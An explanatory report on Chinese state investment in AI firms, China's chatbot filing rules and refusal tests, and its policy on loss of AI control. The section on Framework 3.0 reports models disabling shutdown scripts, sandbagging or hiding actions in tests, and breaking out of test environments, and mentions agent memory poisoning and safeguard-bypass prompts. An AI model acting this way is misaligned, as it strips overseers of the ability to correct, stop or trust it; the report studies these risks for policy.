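Party committees may also influence what AI models are built to value, but they are a poor argument against state investment in particular. Private companies must accept them too, so any influence they have would remain if the state sold all its shares. The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any enterprise with at least three Party members, and company law obliges companies to let it operate. In state-owned enterprises, the committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In private companies, its role varies, and outsiders can rarely tell whether it has any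 part in technical decisions.

### DeepSeek before and after state money

DeepSeek is close to a natural experiment because it developed its best-known models without outside investors. Until 2026 all its money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, also founded (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). Yet when DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the model already declined to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. DeepSeek had no state shareholder at the time, so state ownership cannot have caused this refusal.

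*DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) reported in May 2026 that DeepSeek's first outside funding had come from the Chinese government. However, DeepSeek's founder, Liang, provided about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan raised in the round that closed in June, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The Big Fund did not lead the round, although many had expected it to, and the National AI Industry Investment Fund contributed only about 2 percent of the total. One of Jiang's sources said Liang had told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making models more intelligent. The national fund invested even though official policy puts more weight on industrial uses.

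State-owned companies played a larger part in the second round, in October. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that "some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions" were among the investors, and Yicai Global found their names in company records in November. The round's investors together hold 17.3 percent of DeepSeek through a partnership. China Mobile and an entity under the state-controlled broker CITIC Securities each contributed about 7.7 percent of the money, which gives each about 1.3 percent of DeepSeek. China Telecom, another state-owned operator, contributed less. These three investors and the national fund together own roughly 3 to 4 percent of the company.

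That figure leaves out state money that arrived through private venture firms. It could be considerable, since the state supplies most of the capital in Chinese private equity. Still, none of the named state investors could outvote Liang. It is unclear whether any of them negotiated special rights, such as the board seat that came with a 1 percent stake in ByteDance's subsidiary.

Researchers could test for an effect of state money by putting the same political questions to the open-weight models DeepSeek released before June 2026 and to later ones. If the later models refused more often, state shareholders would be one possible cause, along with changes in China's AI rules and the company's growing need to earn money.

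### 01.AI and its new headquarters

01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, shows more clearly what local state money buys. In November 2023, its Yi-34B model led an international ranking of open models. On 28 October 2026, the company signed an agreement worth hundreds of millions of yuan with state-backed investors from the city of Hangzhou and its Linping district. TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026) reports that, under the agreement, 01.AI will set up its headquarters in Linping and build a base there to help businesses adopt AI.

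The company had already moved in this direction. In September its public platform stopped offering access to models, and Lee says the company now adapts models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM for business customers. About half of its revenue comes from outside China. The investors therefore seem to have supported a change that was under way, although talks with them may have started before it. 01.AI's products now get most of their values from the developers of the underlying models. Linping's officials got a headquarters and will presumably get some jobs, but the company they invested in no longer depends on its own models.

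### Licensing applies to every company

The political behavior of Chinese models may come from rules that bind every developer, rather than from state money. Since 2023, public chatbots and the models behind them have had to pass an official review, which MERICS calls "a de-facto licensing regime". In August 2023, the CAC cleared the search company Baidu's ERNIE Bot and 10 other models. Even a developer funded entirely by a hedge fund has to go through this review if it wants Chinese users.

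The government also has power over companies in which it is not a major investor. When Meta bought Manus, a developer of AI agents, Chinese regulators demanded that Meta undo the purchase, and in August 2026 Manus was about to become independent again, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Resolve in the AI Race* (2026).

If licensing explains the refusals, state-funded and privately funded Chinese models should refuse about the same questions. If state money has its own effect, models from developers with state shareholders should refuse more, or favour the government more, even where the rules leave developers a choice. The usual comparison, between Chinese and American models, cannot show which explanation is right, because the developers both face different laws and have different kinds of owners.

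Comparing Chinese developers by who funds them has become difficult. Few large ones are still free of state money, and those that are may differ in other ways, such as size or customers. Researchers would do better to compare companies by the size of the state's stake, or to follow each company from before its first state investment. Without such results, it remains unclear whether state-funded Chinese models behave differently from privately funded ones.

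For now the licensing explanation is stronger. It is supported by a published legal duty and by DeepSeek's refusals, which occur even though the company is privately owned. The argument that state money shapes values rests mostly on what shareholders could do. State ownership may matter more where licensing does not apply, such as in models that a company sells only abroad or uses only internally.

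### Does state money make everyone hurry?

Another argument against Chinese state investment is that state-backed competition makes developers everywhere rush and so neglect safety, whatever the Party's values are.

Testing a model thoroughly takes time, and a developer that delays a release to do it may lose customers to a faster competitor. Ordinarily, companies that keep cutting prices run out of money, and the competition eases. State investors can keep more companies in business for longer, because they want local industry and national self-sufficiency as well as profit. With more competitors and lower prices, each company has less revenue to spend on safety work, which customers rarely pay for. Buy-back deadlines add to the pressure to release quickly.

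This pressure also affects companies abroad. Wang reports that in February 2026 Chinese models for the first time processed more text than American ones on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. In March, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. American companies have to respond to these cheap rivals, and companies in each country can tell their government that any delay would help the other country. Each government hesitates to slow its developers, even though a loss of control over a powerful system could harm people in both countries. If this is right, Chinese investment would make alignment less certain even if the Party's values were faultless.

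Chinese state money could speed up the AI race, although the race does not depend on it. American companies are racing on private money, and they have much more of it than Chinese companies do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete with one another if the Chinese state invested nothing. But state money could add close rivals, and a company that might take an extra month to test its model when it has one close rival may not risk the delay when it has five.

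DeepSeek is also a problem for the racing argument, because a hedge fund financed it. After DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17 percent in a day, probably the greatest shock a Chinese developer had given the American industry.

Much Chinese state money also goes to AI that is far from the frontier, in keeping with the AI Plus programme. Of the CAC fund's 36 AI investments, only six are in developers of large models, compared with 13 in chip companies and nine in robotics. China Mobile organised 21 of its fund's companies into an AI alliance in 2025; 11 work on applications and four on models. These are counts of companies, so one big investment in a model developer could outweigh many small ones. Some of the chips will also be used to train advanced models.

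This reply has become weaker in 2026, as state investors have invested in the leading model developers. *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng Yu, 2026) reports that two state-backed funds, from Beijing and Shanghai, and a state-owned telecoms company became shareholders in Moonshot AI in the spring. The National AI Industry Investment Fund later led a round in which Moonshot raised more than $3.5 billion. The Chinese state is therefore adding to the race, though so far much less than American private investors are. Its share of the blame will grow if it keeps financing companies like Moonshot and DeepSeek on this scale.

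### Public money for safety research

The state could also counteract the race by paying for safety research that competing companies neglect. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory already works on safety as well as on advanced models, according to MERICS.

There is no reliable figure for the share of Chinese public AI money that goes to safety research. Neither the $184 billion that Beraja and colleagues traced nor the larger total for guidance funds lists safety spending separately. Both totals cover investment funds, whereas much safety research takes place in universities and public laboratories. A laboratory's total budget would not show how much goes to safety either if the same teams work on capabilities and safety.

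Language adds to the difficulty, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The National AI Industry Investment Fund owns 8.95 percent of Chaitin, a cybersecurity company that Sina lists under "AI *anquan*". Chaitin's products help keep intruders out of computer systems, which is different from finding out whether an AI system pursues the aims its developers intended. A total for "AI *anquan*" spending could therefore be large and still include very little research on alignment.

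## What do Chinese rules require an AI model to say and refuse?

Before a company opens a chatbot to the Chinese public, regulators expect the chatbot to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of prohibited questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted ones. These limits come from a technical standard that sets measurable tests for the rules' requirement to "uphold the core socialist values". The requirement is the same for private and state-owned companies. Many of the other requirements deal with fraud, discrimination, privacy and children.

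### The rules in order

China has no single AI law. Its regulators have written separate rules for one technology after another, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls a "small-incision" approach.

| Rule | In force | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Companies file influential algorithms and let users switch off personal recommendations |
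| Provisions on synthetic media | January 2023 | Providers verify users' identities and label synthetic content |
| Interim Measures for generative AI | August 2023 | Public services uphold the core socialist values; influential ones complete an assessment and filing |
| Measures on labelling AI content | September 2025 | AI-generated content carries a visible label and a hidden one |
| Cybersecurity Law, new Article 20 | January 2026 | The state supports AI and strengthens ethics and safety supervision |
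| Measures on AI ethics review | Spring 2026 | Ethics committees review AI projects before they begin |
| Interim Measures on human-like AI | July 2026 | Companion services limit emotional dependence and children's use |

The 2022 provisions cover the algorithms that decide which videos, posts and products people see online. They bar companies from using a customer's buying habits to charge an unreasonably different price, and require them to limit what minors see and for how long, as the law firm Han Kun explains in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). The provisions also created the algorithm filing system that later rules rely on.

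The 2023 provisions cover text, images, sound and video that AI generates or alters, including deepfakes. Article 1 of the official Chinese text lists promoting core socialist values as a purpose. Officials signed the provisions on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the Party's values were in China's AI rules before chatbots became a political concern.

The labelling measures require a mark that people can notice and another in the file's metadata. Platforms have to check the metadata when someone uploads the file. The amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, adopted in October 2025, put AI safety into a statute for the first time, according to Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China*. The amendment gives companies no detailed duties, but it gives the regulators' measures a firmer legal basis.

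Ethics review covers research, unlike most of the other rules. Universities, institutes and companies must set up committees to examine AI projects before work starts, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China. High-risk projects may also need review by outside experts. Legal 500 lists any model with a significant impact on public opinion as high-risk, so a chatbot developer could face political scrutiny well before it has a product to file.

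### Articles 4 and 17 of the Interim Measures

The rules for chatbots are in the Interim Measures, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Article 4, in the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), sets five duties for anyone who provides or uses generative AI:

1. Uphold the core socialist values, and avoid content that Chinese law prohibits. The examples are inciting subversion or the overthrow of the socialist system, endangering national security or harming the nation's image, inciting separatism or undermining social stability, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information".
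2. Take effective measures against discrimination by race, ethnicity, faith, nationality, region, sex, age, profession or health, from the design of the algorithm to the finished service.
3. Respect intellectual property and business secrets, and don't use data or algorithms to compete unfairly.
4. Respect other people's health, image, reputation, privacy and personal information.
5. Take effective measures to make the service more transparent and its output more accurate.

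A company has to make a serious effort to prevent discrimination and improve accuracy, but its duty to uphold the core socialist values is stricter. The text doesn't limit that duty to making an effort, so a single forbidden answer could count as a violation however hard the company tried to prevent it.

Article 17 requires anyone whose service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file the algorithm under the 2022 provisions. The phrase roughly means a service that could change what many people think or bring them together to act, which plainly includes a chatbot that discusses the news with strangers. Article 17 does not specify what the assessment should contain or what score is needed to pass.

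The April 2023 draft was harsher. It would have required a government review of every model and allowed fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), according to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*, which cites Reuters and CNN. The final version limited the review to services open to the public and dropped the fine. Under Article 21, regulators can still punish companies under older laws. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service, which would hurt most developers far more than the dropped fine.

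### How the values become a test

Bit Wise noted in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that foreigners have argued about whether China's rules put AI "in chains" mostly by reading the regulations and comparing drafts. The technical standards are more informative because they show what a company has to measure.

The current standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it in full as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, drafted it with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and some of the companies it covers, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and 01.AI. The letters "GB/T" mark a recommended standard, which has no legal force of its own. But the introduction lists support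 for filing among the standard's purposes, and a company that ignored the standard would need another way to convince the CAC.

An appendix sorts the risks into 31 types in five groups:

- eight types of content that violate the core socialist values;
- nine types of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breaches of privacy;
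- two failures that matter in services such as medical information, namely grossly inaccurate answers and useless ones.

The eight types in the first group nearly repeat the first paragraph of Article 4, ending with "other content prohibited by laws". None of the twelve core values is listed individually, so a model does not have to be tested on whether it favours equality, dedication or friendliness. It passes by avoiding the eight types of content. In effect, the requirement to "uphold" the core values has become a requirement not to contradict them, which is much easier to test and leaves developers considerable freedom in what their models say about ordinary moral questions.

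The company writes three banks of questions and tests the model on samples from them:

| Test | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the model's answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90 percent free of all 31 risks |
| Questions it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions it should not refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5 percent refused |

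People check one sample of 1,000 answers and software checks another, and at least 90 percent of the answers in each sample must pass. The question bank must cover all 31 risks in every language the service supports, with at least 50 questions on each kind of political or discriminatory content and 20 on each of the other risks. The questions that the model should refuse only have to cover the political and discriminatory risks.

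The ceiling on refusals prevents a developer from passing by making the model refuse everything. The permitted questions must include some about China's political system, history, ethnic groups, beliefs and "heroic martyrs", the people the Party honours for dying for the country. Under the main text of the standard, a model should refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to elicit illegal or "unhealthy" content.

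Taken literally, that would make many political refusals a fault. A student who asks how many people died in the famine of 1959 to 1961 is not being extreme. But the answer must not harm "the national image", one of the risks in the first group, and the standard has no exception for accurate information. The developer can have the model give the official account, leave out the awkward parts, or treat the question as an attempt to elicit forbidden content and refuse it. Because the company writes its own question banks, it can avoid the problem in the test by leaving the famine out of both, but it can't avoid it once the public starts asking.

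Specialised models may refuse more questions. A chatbot for tax advice need not answer questions about Chinese history, but the standard then moves those questions into the bank it must refuse. The standard therefore encourages developers of narrow products to make them refuse all political questions.

The pass marks are less strict than they look in one respect, because they are averages. A company could meet the minimum requirements with 500 questions that the model should refuse, only 20 of them about subversion. A model that answered all 20 and refused the other 480 would still pass, with a score of 96 percent. Regulators are very unlikely to approve such a model, and Article 4 makes no allowance for a 5 percent failure rate. Developers therefore have good reason to aim well above the pass mark on the subjects officials care about most, though the published numbers don't show how far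 above.

### A chatbot goes through filing

Suppose a start-up in Guangzhou has trained its own model and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot called Lychee. The start-up does much of the work before any official sees the chatbot.

The standard begins with the training text. Before collecting text from a website, the start-up must sample it and leave the site out if more than 5 percent of the sample contains any of the political, discriminatory, commercial or personal violations. A source can be an entire domain name, so if a foreign newspaper's China coverage puts it over the limit, its sports and science pages could be excluded too. After collection, the start-up samples the text again and filters what remains. It must check at least 4,000 items by hand, and 96 percent of them must be clean. Foreign text is allowed, but the start-up must combine it "reasonably" with domestic text.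 The standard doesn't give a ratio.

In post-training, the start-up hires people to write and grade examples of safe answers. These workers must pass an assessment that covers the relevant laws, and a second person must approve every safety example. The company compiles a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it at least once a week. It then runs the three tests and retrains Lychee where it fails. The standard therefore affects the training text, post-training and the filter, which are the three stages at which values enter an AI service.

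The Guangzhou government's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes the two filings that come next. One is for the algorithm and includes a signed commitment, an account of how the company manages algorithm safety, a self-assessment and the information it proposes to make public. The other is for the model and goes to the provincial office of the CAC, then to the national one. Officials may ask where the training data came from and how staff labelled it, and Article 19 obliges the company to explain. In Beijing, which offers applicants individual guidance, the average filing time has fallen to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

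If the filing succeeds, Lychee receives a number, which the CAC publishes. The start-up must show the model's name and number prominently in the app. If the start-up had built Lychee on a model that another company had already filed, it would have needed only a simpler registration with the local CAC office.

After launch, the start-up must watch what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" content. When Lychee produces something illegal, Article 14 requires the start-up to stop it, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities. The start-up must also do another internal assessment for any major update. If it puts a small version of Lychee on phones, it must include a keyword filter that runs on the phone itself and keeps a safety log the start-up can upload or export.

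Foreign companies must also go through the filing process. In November 2026, Apple's AI service completed filing for use on tablets and laptops, according to a headline on the page of Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). If a service offered from abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the CAC ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps linked to ChatGPT because they lacked the necessary licence, according to Han Kun's earlier analysis of the filing rules.

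### Who is exempt

The Interim Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A laboratory can train a model that answers any political question, as long as the public in mainland China cannot use it. Without filing a chatbot, a steelmaker can run it for its engineers, and a company can sell it in Brazil or, going by the wording of Article 2, in Hong Kong.

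The filing requirement in Article 17 also seems not to cover services that are open to the public but could hardly influence public opinion, such as a tool that removes the background from photographs. These services would still have to comply with Article 4.

It is less clear how the rules apply to open-weight models. The Measures regulate services, including access through programming interfaces, and someone who only publishes a model's parameters is arguably not providing a service. But many developers of open-weight models also run a chatbot in China, and training one model is cheaper than training two. A developer may therefore build the Chinese rules into the version that foreigners download, though no rule requires this. It could also leave the rules out of the model and rely on a filter in China. The law allows both, so only tests of the models can show which approach developers have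 chosen.

### Companions and children

The newest rules apply to chatbots that act as friends, relatives or lovers. The CAC published a draft in December 2025. It issued the final text with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of speaking to provide continuing emotional interaction. They don't cover customer service, work assistants or teaching tools unless those do the same.

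Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through the text article by article. The limits for minors are the strictest part:

- No provider may offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner, virtual relative or other intimate relationship.
- Children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent for any other human-like service.
- Providers must identify minors and move them to a special mode with time limits and reminders that the companion is not real.
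- Parents can receive safety alerts, see summaries of use, block particular characters and restrict spending.

Adults get some protection too. Providers may not flatter users excessively, encourage emotional dependence or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions. After every two hours of continuous use, they must remind users how long they have been talking, and they may not obstruct someone who wants to leave. If a user seems likely to commit suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft had required a human to take over the conversation, which AI Safety in China expected companies to find difficult at scale.

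These rules address an alignment problem, since rewarding a model for pleasing users can easily teach it to flatter them. Parents in most countries would welcome the rules. But the same list of prohibitions begins with subversion, separatism and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own. Even providers of AI companions for lonely pensioners must follow these prohibitions and choose training data that conforms to the core socialist values.

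Some companies changed their products quickly. A reporter for the overseas edition of People's Daily, in *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026), found that the apps EVE and MoMood now require adults to enter their name, identity number and an emergency contact. Some platforms lock minors out from ten at night until six in the morning. Enforcement against other companies may be hard, because fines are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone comes to harm. Zhang Ying (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, points out that people also become dependent on general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which a definition based on the type of service may miss.

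### Protecting users and protecting the Party

Article 4 puts the core socialist values first, but only three of the 31 risks listed in the standard clearly concern protecting the Party or the state: subversion, harm to national security or image, and threats to unity or stability. Two more, "false and harmful information" and other illegal content, are broad enough to serve the same purpose. The remaining 26 include terrorism, pornography, sex discrimination, defamation and breaches of privacy, which many governments restrict in some form.

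The weight the standard gives each group fits that expectation better than the count does. Companies need at least 200 keywords for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but none for privacy or defamation. The questions a model must refuse come from the same two groups. The first group also includes terrorism and obscenity, so these figures don't measure political censorship alone. But they show that the standard relies on blocking for political content and treats most harms to individuals more leniently.

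Other duties protect users. Companies must let users opt out of training on their conversations, within four clicks if the option is in a menu, and must get separate consent before training on sensitive personal information. Courts have added further protections. According to Legal 500, the Beijing Internet Court ruled against a companion app that had used a real person's name and likeness without permission, and courts in other cases recognised a right to one's own voice.

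Several rules both protect people and help the authorities monitor speech. Identity checks help to catch fraudsters and keep children away from virtual romantic partners, but they also let the company, and the police if they ask, find out who typed a political question. Labels on AI-generated content help people recognise deepfakes, but also help officials trace satirical ones. The Interim Measures forbid companies from unlawfully sharing users' conversations but require them to report illegal activity, so users' privacy depends on what counts as illegal. In China, that includes some speech that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects.

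The system is difficult to judge as a whole. Someone who wants AI to respect widely shared values could support the rules on discrimination, consent, children and labelling almost without change. But the same regulator enforces these and the political rules through the same filing, and a company cannot accept one set without the other.

### Enforcement

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and another 955 apps had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). More services completed filing in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025. The filing process evidently does not stop Chinese companies from launching products, although the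 totals leave out applicants who failed or gave up. Only one of the 133 services filed in September and October was a human-like companion.

The CAC also runs campaigns against products already on the market. In April 2026 it began one against companies that reviewed content poorly, neglected their training data, left out labels, spread false information or had not filed. In the first phase it dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (July 2026). In June it opened a website where the public can report violations.

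The 14,000 products are more than six times the number that had filed or registered by October. Many small developers seem to have ignored the rules until the campaign, or not to have known the rules applied to them. But "dealt with" can mean anything from a warning to removal, and the totals don't separate fraud and pornography from political speech, so they are poor evidence of the CAC's priorities. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter demands, such as those on copyright and personal information in training data, when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so often. A regulator can find a forbidden answer by typing a question, but it would have to inspect a company's records to find out whether people consented to the use of their data.

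### The planned AI law

At a press conference on 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the NDRC, said that China would speed up work on a "basic and comprehensive" AI law. Caixin reported that Wang also promised further laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life of an AI system. Wang gave no date, and the government has not published a draft.

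Plans for an AI law have gone back and forth. The NPC included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Chambers saw a shift away from a separate law and towards relying on existing laws. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued that a unified law would be premature or too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. By July, the NDRC was talking about speeding up the law. The November statement is the clearest sign so far that the government wants one, but Chinese laws usually go through several published drafts, so the current measures will probably continue to apply to companies for some time.

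Legal scholars have written several drafts of their own. One by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposes a dedicated AI regulator and licences for high-risk activities. Another, from Nanjing University, is only 13 pages long and would leave the details to later rules.

The Nanjing draft would limit the state's own use of AI, which the existing measures for companies mostly do not. It would also ban "large-scale unlawful surveillance", much as UNESCO's recommendation opposes mass surveillance. However, the word "unlawful" would leave the government free to decide which surveillance the ban covers. The scholars' drafts have no legal force, and Wang did not mention limits on the state.

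## Does China regulate the risk of losing control of AI?

China has regulated this risk only lightly so far. Chinese regulators have described in growing detail how people might lose the ability to correct, restrain or shut down an AI system, but mostly in guidance that no company has to follow. The tests a chatbot must pass before launch do not cover loss of control. None of the 31 risks in the filing standard concerns a model that deceives its testers or resists shutdown, so Lychee, the imaginary chatbot from Guangzhou, could do both and still pass. The Interim Measures also exempt models a company uses only internally, although a developer could lose control of a model before releasing it.

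This gap concerns alignment in the technical sense, which people in every country have reason to want, whatever they think of the Party's values.

### The 2025 framework

China's main document on the risk of losing control of AI is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has revised every year since 2024. TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 in September 2025. The CAC guided the work, and contributors included Alibaba and Huawei, according to the Carnegie Endowment analysis *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

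The framework covers nearly 30 risks, from flaws in the technology to harmful uses and wider effects such as lost jobs. It matches specific risks with technical countermeasures. For example, to reduce the risk that terrorists could learn from a model how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, it proposes that developers keep sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data.

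An appendix on trustworthy AI begins with loss of control. It calls for a control system at critical stages, so that humans make the final decision. The drafters also suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. These are sensible precautions, but an off switch helps only if somebody notices the problem in time and the AI system cannot disable the switch. It also does little once a model's parameters are public, because a developer can turn off its own service but not the copies on other people's computers. For open-weight models, the drafters proposed only better assessment of how flaws spread to models built on them, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

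Version 2.0 also introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The grade depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the grades into a formal standard.

The framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency, but they expect China to turn its guidance into standards and rules much faster. They note that within four months of version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out, and that by October 2025 the standards on labelling AI content were in force. Labelling is easier to regulate than loss of control, though, because an inspector can see whether a file carries a label, while nobody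 has a reliable test for whether a model would resist correction.

According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC was in no hurry to follow its chatbot rules with other binding rules, and instead kept its influence through TC260's annual updates. But in 2026 it issued binding rules on AI companions, so it is still willing to bind companies when it considers a danger immediate enough and knows what to require.

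### Version 3.0 and AI agents

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, is much more specific about loss of control. In the preface, the drafters observe that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. They see signs that AI is beginning to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and want people to watch whether it will outrun human foresight and control. They also describe several kinds of behavior that the industry has reported:

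- Some models refused to stop when a user told them to shut down, and changed or disabled the shutdown script so that they could continue the task.
- Some noticed that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done in order to get a better evaluation.
- Some exploited flaws in an isolated test environment to raise their scores, and broke into real systems outside it.

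The first example shows the weakness of the one-click control that the 2025 drafters had recommended. The second means that a regulator could run a thorough test and still get the wrong answer. TC260 does not name the models, but American companies had disclosed similar cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published that September, describes four in which its models broke into real systems during tests. Chinese officials are probably learning about loss of control partly from what American companies publish.

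TC260 attributes part of the problem to training, as an American alignment researcher might. It says a model fails to absorb its safety rules if developers do too little "safety alignment".

Version 3.0 also has a separate section and a long appendix on agents. An agent may misuse its permissions, misunderstand its instructions or act on false information that an attacker has planted in its memory. The drafters warn that an agent with a legitimate task might decide on its own to attack a computer network because that would help it finish. Earlier in 2026, TC260 published a 90-page report on agents, which AI Safety in China summarised. Most of the 11 threats it listed were everyday ones, such as data leaks and one failure setting off others, but its countermeasures included limiting agents' autonomy and giving people ways to intervene.

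The new framework is still voluntary. In a state television interview on 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law said that regulators can use it to assess companies, and that companies that follow it may also win more trust from customers. This gives a cautious company reasons to comply, but a company under pressure to release quickly can decide to risk annoying a regulator.

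The regulators also lack the tests they would need. Wang Zhiwei works at the CAC's data and technology centre, which helped to write version 3.0, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), he said that China urgently needed regular professional tests for poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safeguards. Li Yangchun, of another institute that worked on the framework, described a system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators make spot checks. This system would be stricter than the filing process, in which companies write their own questions, but the outside bodies would still need to know what to test for.

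### Steps from guidance to duty

The closest thing to a new legal duty in 2026 came from a Supreme People's Court opinion on AI, analysed in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026). Under the opinion, a provider of generative AI that exists only as software is liable for harm only if it was at fault. The official commentary adds that the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer and provider must take. The court set a stricter standard for robots and other AI with a physical body.

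A developer that releases a highly autonomous agent with weak controls may therefore have to pay for the damage. A court might look to the TC260 framework when deciding how careful the developer should have been, although that is speculation. Liability is a limited remedy for loss of control because it comes after the harm, and the worst accidents could cause more damage than any company could pay for.

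Other steps are less advanced:

- Early in 2026 TC260 created a working group on AI safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* expected one of its first tasks to be a new list of standards to go with the framework. Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that researches AI safety and publishes the newsletter.
- TC260 has also issued guidelines for classifying and responding to AI emergencies, but they pay little attention to the dangers of the most advanced models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.
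- The government is turning its principles into rules for agents that would leave decisions with the user, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026).

The boldest proposal comes from Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led one of the expert drafts of an AI law. He wants China to pass a comprehensive AI law and then take further measures, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. One of these is a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or use of an AI technology that threatens human survival, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Unlike the filing rules, this power could apply to a model before its release, but under Zhou's plan it would have to come after the AI law that the NDRC promised in November 2026.

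### Who tests the models

Britain and the United States set up government institutes that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. China's self-described counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), does not appear to do such testing. It began in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit, and its main purpose is to represent China in international discussions, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

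CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, and its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. Singer and colleagues found its claim to government support credible but could not establish the exact relationship. They suspect that the government backs it mainly to have a place in international talks. That summer, CnAISDA hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event.

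Some of CnAISDA's members do test models. They look for answers that would harm China's national image, but also for help with making dangerous chemicals. The most active is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT. In 2025 it tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. Concordia AI gives the main results:

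| What CAICT tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Non-experts asking for attack code | 32.7 percent of attempts produced working code |
| Attack code that could do real harm without changes | 9.5 percent of outputs |
| Advanced prompts designed to get around safeguards | The models rejected fewer than 40 percent |
| Requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes | The models resisted 53.7 percent |

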